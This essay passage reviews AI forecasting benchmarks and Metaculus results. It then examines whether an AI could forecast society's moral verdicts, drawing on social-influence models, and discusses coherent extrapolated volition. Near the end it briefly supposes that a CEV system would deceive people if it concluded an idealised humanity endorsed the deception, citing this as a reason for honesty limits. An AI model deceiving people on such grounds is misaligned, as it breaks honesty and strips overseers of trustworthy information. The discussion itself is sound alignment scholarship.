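The result on market questions also needs a benchmark, because forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price, which combines the judgment of many people, and could simply repeat it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared 527 forecasters with that strategy, using results up to 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after Dominus corrected for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

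This resembles the result of the Fragile Families Challenge, where elaborate models barely improved on a simple one. However, a correction for 527 tests is strict and could hide a small but real advantage. Betting profits suggest that some AI systems find mistakes in market prices. The Hindustan Times reports that one company, FutureSearch, had increased a $100,000 portfolio on the betting site Kalshi by 6% since June, and that a developer of a rival system, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

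Both results can be true. A gambler can choose to bet only when his system strongly disagrees with the market, whereas a forecaster on ForecastBench has to give a probability for every question. The largest profits are also the ones that become news. Preseen's developer had the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and some of the gamblers with the best returns were probably very lucky.

AI systems, superforecasters and markets now have similar accuracy on these questions. They may all be close to the limit of what can be predicted, or they may miss the same things because they rely on the same news.

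### AI systems against current human forecasters

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving the same new questions to people and AI systems, or bots. The people are ten "Pros" whom it selects for their record on the platform and their clear explanations of their reasoning. It chooses the bot team by performance on a separate set of questions, so a bot cannot join the team because of lucky answers on the questions used to compare bots with people.

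*FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament held from January to April 2026. The tournament had 297 scored questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. All the questions resolved by May. Bots could not see the Pros' forecasts and had 90 minutes to answer each question, while the Pros had three days and could discuss the question with one another.

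For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the Pros is:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for the true answer / Pros' probability for the true answer)

If the bots gave 80% to something that happened and the Pros gave 90%, the bots score −11.8. Zero means they did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average scores since the series began. The last column converts them into a ratio of probabilities, as if every question had been of the yes-or-no type:

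| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' typical probability for the true answer, relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | 99.7% |

The gap between the Pros and the bots nearly closed between mid-2025 and early 2026. The Pros stayed ahead in both 2026 seasons, but neither lead was statistically significant. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from a Pro lead of about five points to a bot lead of about two.

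The best human forecasters, taken individually, kept an advantage over the bots for longer. Nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. A team of the ten best bots scored better in the summer (−0.3) than a team of all 274 (−12.1). *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that skilled human forecasters use language models themselves, which is making the comparison between humans and machines less clear.

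The result that got the most attention came on 5 September 2026, when an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. Jeffrey Liang had built the winning bot by himself in less than 150 hours. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times lists some of the questions, such as how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Entrants could revise their forecasts during the four-month contest, and those who were closest to the truth for longest earned the most points.

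The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches with the Pros, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters and many answer only a few questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, a basic Metaculus bot came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but only 54 of them had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those 54. Answering more questions brings an advantage that has little to do with judgment. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such victories to exhibition matches. Still, the Cup results and the Pros' shrinking lead together make it hard to maintain that AI forecasters are still far behind.

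### Earlier claims and leaked answers

Researchers had claimed parity before 2026, but mostly from backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. Backtests are quick and provide many questions, but the outcome may be in the model's training data, or a search may return an article from after the event. Telling the model to ignore what it learned in training does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to answer as if they had not seen the outcomes had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that had not seen them.

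*AIA Forecaster* (2025), one of the more careful examples, reports that its system scored 0.108 on two completed rounds of ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). The researchers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results, which could matter when the lead is only 0.003. They also tested the system on 64 live market questions, too few to show whether it forecast better or worse than the market. In its review, Metaculus considered this the best of the early claims but did not accept it as proof.

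### Horizons, moral questions and social influence

The live tests measure short-range forecasting well. The tournaments and the Cup end within about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in early 2026 that the ForecastBench questions with known answers mostly had the shortest horizons. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgment is probably still better over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked.

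AI systems will readily give longer-range forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. After a few minutes of research, the system gave a 7% chance, with sensible reasons. Nobody can score that forecast for 14 years, and even then a single outcome would provide very little evidence of whether the system's 7% forecasts come true 7% of the time.

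Skill at forecasting a few months ahead may not carry over to forecasting decades ahead, because different habits are useful at each range. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for the next four months, but over thirty years it would lead a forecaster to miss the changes in moral opinion that are most worth predicting.

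Few of the questions concern moral attitudes. Social science is one of 17 categories in the Metaculus tournament. *AIA Forecaster* criticizes the live benchmarks for including questions on chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is closer to the social sciences, with forecasts of political events by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems. But expert forecasts are available for only six focal events, and the groups forecast on different dates. The attitudes to race and gender in the Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments are closer to moral opinion than anything on these benchmarks, but the forecasters in those tournaments were human.

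Questions about new practices are often conditional, such as whether most people would approve of a treatment if clinics began to offer it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Newer systems may have improved. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. For example, approval might be higher in futures where a treatment becomes legal only because legislators waited for opinion to shift. Legalising it earlier would then not produce the same approval.

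Some events in these tests depend on people influencing one another, most obviously podcast rankings, but also elections and oil prices. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions that the new companies hope to forecast a Shakira song's chart performance. But a forecaster who predicts next month's podcast rankings can see this month's, so the prediction is an early-observation forecast.

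None of these tests has an AI forecast the same social process in several parallel worlds. Hashemi and colleagues come closest with their simulated Music Lab, but they studied how groups of models behave and did not ask a model to forecast what people would do.

Language models can also predict the results of social experiments, which seems a natural way to test their understanding of influence. A fair test needs experiments that nobody has yet reported, because a model's training data may include published results. Even then, most experiments measure an average effect, such as how much more unequal downloads become when people see one another's choices. A model could predict that effect perfectly without being able to predict which song would become most popular in a particular group of listeners. Forecasting a society's moral opinion is much more like predicting the winning song, because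 the forecast is about a single outcome and not an average over many.

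## Whether these limits apply to AI forecasts of collective moral judgments

If forecasting a moral verdict is like predicting the winning song, even an AI far more capable than today's might fail at it. Someone who believes this could argue as follows:

1. People form moral verdicts on new practices while watching one another.
2. This feedback lets a society with the same starting values end in different verdicts.
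3. Which verdict it reaches depends on early events that no data collected beforehand contain.
4. Greater intelligence removes only reducible error.
5. So no AI could reliably name the verdict in advance.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. Feedback can lead to different verdicts, but it may not do so for every practice, so an AI might predict the verdicts on some practices but not others. To reach the general conclusion, we would need evidence that feedback usually outweighs everything else that shapes moral opinion.

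Much of the evidence for unpredictability concerns individuals, so it can't show that the same limits apply to AI forecasts of collective moral judgments. The Fragile Families Challenge, the Dutch birth forecasts and the studies of lifespan show how hard it is to predict what will happen to one person, but separate accidents in individual lives largely cancel out in a national total. Tweets are a closer comparison, because how widely a tweet is shared depends on many people's choices, but a count of retweets doesn't measure how many readers approved.

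The most relevant evidence comes from parallel-worlds experiments on songs and unfamiliar political statements, and from mathematical models of people who influence one another. The Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments did cover national attitudes, but they tested human experts and don't show how well a better forecaster could have done.

### What else shapes moral opinion

The conformity experiments found that people pay attention to one another's moral judgments. But someone who hears of a new embryo treatment usually has more to base her judgment on than a visitor to the Music Lab did. She may already believe that embryos have the same rights as children, or she may be infertile and have a strong interest in the treatment whatever her neighbours think. She may also learn facts that change her mind, as many people apparently did when the first IVF baby was born healthy.

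These influences are only partly independent of other people's opinions. She probably learned her beliefs about embryos from her family or church, and her friends affect which arguments she hears. A long-standing legal ban may reflect values most people would hold without seeing anyone else's answer. But if a legislature bans a new treatment after an early scandal, nobody sees the treatment work, and the effects of the scandal may last much longer than a false lead in a song chart.

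So people do form moral judgments while watching one another, but the argument holds only if the feedback is also strong enough to change the result.

### When the same values lead to different verdicts

The clearest support for the argument comes from a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, which *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) re-examined. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to support a new practice openly. Each has a threshold, the number of supporters they need to see before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 joins first, which leads the person with a threshold of 1 to join, and so on until all 100 have joined.

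If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first supporter still comes forward, but nobody else joins after seeing only one, so support stops there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. A survey of the two groups would show almost no difference in their attitudes, yet one ends with unanimous support and the other with a single supporter.

This fragility depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko instead gave each person a probability of taking part:

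p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold and L is the share of the group already taking part, both in percent. The number m sets how closely people follow their thresholds. At m = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2% who sees 1% taking part has a 45% chance per round of joining, so one missing person no longer stops the process. Someone with a threshold of 50% would still almost certainly hold back.

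They then simulated groups of 100 people drawn at random from a population with an average threshold of 25%. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With slight randomness (m = 0.2), almost every group reached full participation within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained hard to predict.

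Chance in individual decisions can make a large society more predictable, because in a large group someone is likely to join even where a gap in people's thresholds would otherwise stop participation from spreading. This is a serious objection to the argument, though it comes from simulations in which everyone sees the same total number of participants. It also doesn't hold when too few people are willing to go first. Collective action is then certain to fail if people follow their thresholds exactly, so randomness makes the outcome less predictable by occasionally leading enough people to start. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

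Experiments also suggest that strong preferences limit what feedback can do. Salganik and colleagues reported that the best songs in the Music Lab rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well. In all seven of van de Rijt's main trials, the more appealing option eventually overtook a false leader. The same limit may apply to some moral judgments, since few people in the video-call experiment accepted killing a healthy patient for his organs, even under pressure from the group.

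Feedback is most likely to decide the verdict when private opinion is nearly balanced, or when penalties for dissent keep an early majority in place. We don't know how many new practices meet either condition, and we can't estimate the proportion from the partisan experiment because researchers deliberately chose statements on which people had weak opinions.

### Whether an AI could foresee the early events

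In public life, unlike in the experiments, the early movers are often party leaders, bishops, judges or patients' groups. An AI could read their public statements on related subjects and might predict fairly well which of them would oppose an embryo treatment. But leaders sometimes act out of character, as President Nixon did when he imposed wage and price controls. The AI would also have to predict events that nobody decides, such as whether the first treated child will be healthy.

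Macy and Evtushenko's simulations help show how much of this error an AI could remove. The simulations separated the effect of who happened to be in a group from that of chance in each person's decisions. In the cases that remained unpredictable despite individual randomness, most of the variation came from who was in the group. The members and their thresholds are fixed before anyone acts, so a forecaster who knew them could predict much more than one who knew only the population's average.

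A forecaster would need to measure people's thresholds very precisely. In Granovetter's example, a forecaster who misjudged one person's threshold by one point could predict unanimous support where there would be almost none. People may not know their own thresholds, and a survey would have to ask how they would react to levels of support they have never seen. An AI with very detailed records of people's behaviour might do better than a survey, but nobody has shown that it could measure thresholds this accurately.

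An AI could also wait and revise its forecast as opinion forms. In the partisan experiment by Macy and colleagues, the first ten answers already helped predict the rest. By waiting, the AI would see some of the early events that it couldn't have known in advance. This would help a regulator who can allow a small trial and postpone the main decision, but it doesn't help with a decision that must be made before the practice exists or one that nobody can reverse.

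### What greater intelligence could remove

With a given set of information, intelligence can remove only reducible error, almost by definition. But an intelligent system may also find new information, which changes the ceiling on its accuracy. Yan and Rahal make this point about measurements that no one has yet thought to make. We therefore can't infer the ceiling for an advanced AI's forecasts of moral opinion from the ceilings that researchers have estimated for tweets and births.

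Even a superintelligent AI would probably face some limit. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such an AI should act on humanity's considered wishes, but he doubted that it could predict people perfectly, because quantum events would make a simulation diverge from the real person regardless of computing power. He also worried that a sufficiently detailed simulation might itself be a person, so ethics might limit how accurate the AI's predictions could be.

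Yudkowsky hoped that populations would be easier to predict than individuals. In his example, the AI is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation of people's wishes would have between 78% and 82% of them agreeing with a proposition. That standard is demanding if people's opinions are correlated. If the errors follow a bell curve, it requires a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. By the formula for correlated opinions, the correlation between two people's answers, beyond what the AI can already explain, could then be no more than about 0.0004.

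A correlation of 0.04 would be about a hundred times too large. If one unforeseen event were equally likely to raise or lower everyone's chance of agreeing by three percentage points, the result would always fall outside Yudkowsky's range. He might reply that the AI could foresee nearly all such events or exclude them from its extrapolation. But the size of the population alone does not justify his confidence.

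### Three kinds of forecast

The argument is about naming a verdict in advance. An AI could also give a probability for each possible verdict, or list the verdicts it rules out.

An AI might forecast a single verdict, such as that most people will approve of an embryo treatment within twenty years. The argument succeeds against such forecasts when feedback decides the outcome and the AI can't observe the early events, because even an AI that knew the exact odds could often be wrong. A single forecast could still be reliable when private opinion leans strongly one way and few people follow the crowd.

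The argument doesn't rule out accurate probabilities for each verdict. In a Pólya urn, the luck of the early draws decides the result, yet anyone who knows the rules can calculate the exact chance of each result before the first draw.

Such a forecast can be enough to act on. Let p be the chance that people will come to approve of a practice, c the cost of permitting something they later condemn, and b the cost of forbidding something they would have accepted. Permitting the practice has the lower expected cost when:

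p > c / (b + c)

If wrongly permitting an action is four times as bad as wrongly forbidding it, the AI should permit it only if the chance of approval is above 80%. It should therefore refuse at a forecast of 70%, even though approval is more likely than not.

The right probability is hard to find because a moral controversy, unlike the urn, has no known rules. An AI's record on questions that resolve within months is also weak evidence of how well it can forecast verdicts that may take decades to settle.

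**A list of verdicts ruled out.** This forecast needs only limits on how far opinion can move. Suppose a poll finds what people think before they see anyone else's answer, and social influence can move approval by at most a certain number of points. These are the possible ranges for final approval with a limit of 14 points, the average shift in the video-call experiment, and with an invented limit of 30:

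| Approval without influence | Range with a 14-point limit | Range with a 30-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76–100% | 60–100% |
| 70% | 56–84% | 40–100% |
| 55% | 41–69% | 25–85% |
| 15% | 1–29% | 0–45% |

Under either limit, a forecaster could rule out majority disapproval in the top row and majority approval in the bottom row. With 70% initial approval, she could rule out majority disapproval only if influence were weak. At 55%, she couldn't rule out either verdict. The argument weakens this kind of forecast least, but the forecast is least informative about closely divided questions, where people would most want guidance.

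It also assumes that people's underlying values stay the same. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and suggests that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A forecaster in 1800 who relied on the opinions of the time would probably have ruled out its general acceptance. A careful forecaster should therefore exclude fewer verdicts when forecasting over longer periods.

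### Coherent extrapolated volition

Some proposals would have an AI act on what people would come to approve of, instead of what they approve of now. The best known is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so Fred's volition is for box B, which he would ask for if he knew the facts.

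CEV applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they had their facts right, had more time to think, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes they shared.

Forecasting what people would want under ideal conditions, as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires, differs from forecasting what they will actually think. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a reference website, rejects simply asking an AI what civilisations will believe in a thousand years, because people might have accidentally damaged their own minds by then. A forecaster that acts on its forecast can also change the outcome. CEV avoids treating every future opinion as an improvement, but nobody can score the AI's answer because nobody will ever observe what people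 would have wanted under ideal conditions.

The limits on predicting social outcomes still matter because coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) includes people's influence on one another. Yudkowsky thought that social interaction helps people become better, so he wanted the AI to take account of it rather than extrapolate what each person would decide alone. If feedback between people can lead real societies with the same values to different verdicts, it could presumably do so in the AI's extrapolation too.

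### Spread and muddle

Yudkowsky's original proposal allowed for cases in which a person's extrapolated volition is unpredictable. He called this unpredictability "spread." For instance, there might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. The uncertainty could come from quantum randomness, facts the AI doesn't know, or calculations too long to carry out. Spread therefore includes both irreducible error and error that more data or computing power could remove.

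"Muddle" is his word for self-contradiction, such as not wanting a banana once you have one but complaining if you don't get one. A society would be muddled if people would demand an embryo treatment wherever it was banned and demand a ban wherever it was legal. If instead half of the futures the AI extrapolates led to nearly universal approval of the treatment and half to nearly universal disapproval, that would be spread. An AI could describe the spread with probabilities, but even perfect foresight wouldn't tell it which policy muddled people wanted.

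Where humanity's course isn't predictable, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open until people decided. If there was too much spread and muddle, it should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely. CEV therefore doesn't require the AI to give a verdict on every question, and the five-step argument doesn't refute it.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the essay he decided that these rules about agreement might not belong in the AI's initial design, because requiring near-unanimity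 could make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct.

He was willing to accept some kinds of path dependence as long as people ended up in a good world. Different reasonable designs might lead to different final versions of CEV, and a bird outside the programmers' window might affect which one they built. But he conceded that too much spread among the final versions would defeat the proposal, because the question of what humanity wanted would have no answer.

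It is unclear whether extrapolation would increase spread. A reader's comment on *CEV*, a forum post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation, argues that people's ideals diverge more than their practical wishes, so agreement becomes harder the further an AI extrapolates. The reader suggests first finding what people agree on, then extrapolating only that. Yudkowsky thought extrapolation could either increase or reduce spread. Someone undecided between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably choose Australia if he became a nicer person, but someone unsure what kind of person to become might be uncertain about hundreds of later decisions.

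In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, public evidence makes a crowd more likely to reach the right answer, which gives some support to the hopeful view of disagreements about facts. The model assumes that the same choice is right for everyone, so this support doesn't extend to disagreements over values.

### What an AI should do when people would not agree

Arbital's version of CEV has the AI act only where most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree. For example, nearly everyone might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, even if they never agreed on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent the paperclip outcome and let people choose their own toppings. This approach depends mainly on predicting which outcomes people would reject under almost any course of events, and the argument from limits on prediction weakens that kind of forecast least.

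Many moral disputes are harder to leave alone than differences of taste. People who believe that an embryo treatment kills a human being won't regard letting each couple decide as neutral. Keeping the treatment unavailable until opinion settles isn't neutral either, since some patients will become too old to have children while they wait. An AI that leaves options open still has to decide what people may do in the meantime.

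Arbital treats a general failure to agree as a sign that the designers have chosen a silly way to extrapolate people's wishes. This inference could be right, but it could also lead the designers to discard a true result. Arbital warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally seemed acceptable would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

Even perfect forecasts of each person's wishes wouldn't settle how to combine them. Arbital discusses a bargaining procedure in which one randomly selected person would decide everything if no deal were reached. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to this procedure. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as the others' heaven would be good. For the other 99%, the expected value of no deal would be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 ×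 100 = −0.01. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would have reason to accept almost any deal, and the 1% could demand nearly everything.

Later writers differ on how much human agreement an AI needs. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) argues that people can keep disagreeing as long as the outcomes satisfy all of them within the limits of available resources. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for an AI to discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint and aims to support many different people and goals.

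The parallel-worlds experiments give these doubts some support. If similar groups can settle on different answers, there may be no single answer for an AI to find. But the experiments don't show that people would disagree about everything, and the more modest form of CEV requires agreement only on some questions.

An AI could rely less on forecasts if researchers asked people more about their values now. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) presents such a method, Moral Graph Elicitation, as an attempt to do what CEV describes. The method collects people's values, links each to the situations where it applies, and combines them into a target for AI systems. Researchers can check people's answers, which they can't do with an extrapolation. However, those answers may reflect early accidents in the society where people grew up, just as a survey within one of the partisan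 worlds would have reflected that world's history.

*Position* (2026) proposes limits that even humanity's extrapolated wishes could not override. An AI would have to be accurate, honest and competent and follow predictable rules, because these qualities help people achieve almost any goal. A CEV system would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would endorse some well-meant deception, but an AI bound by these limits would not. The AI could follow such limits without forecasting anyone's opinion, but someone would still have to choose them. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into CEV because he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he set down ten.
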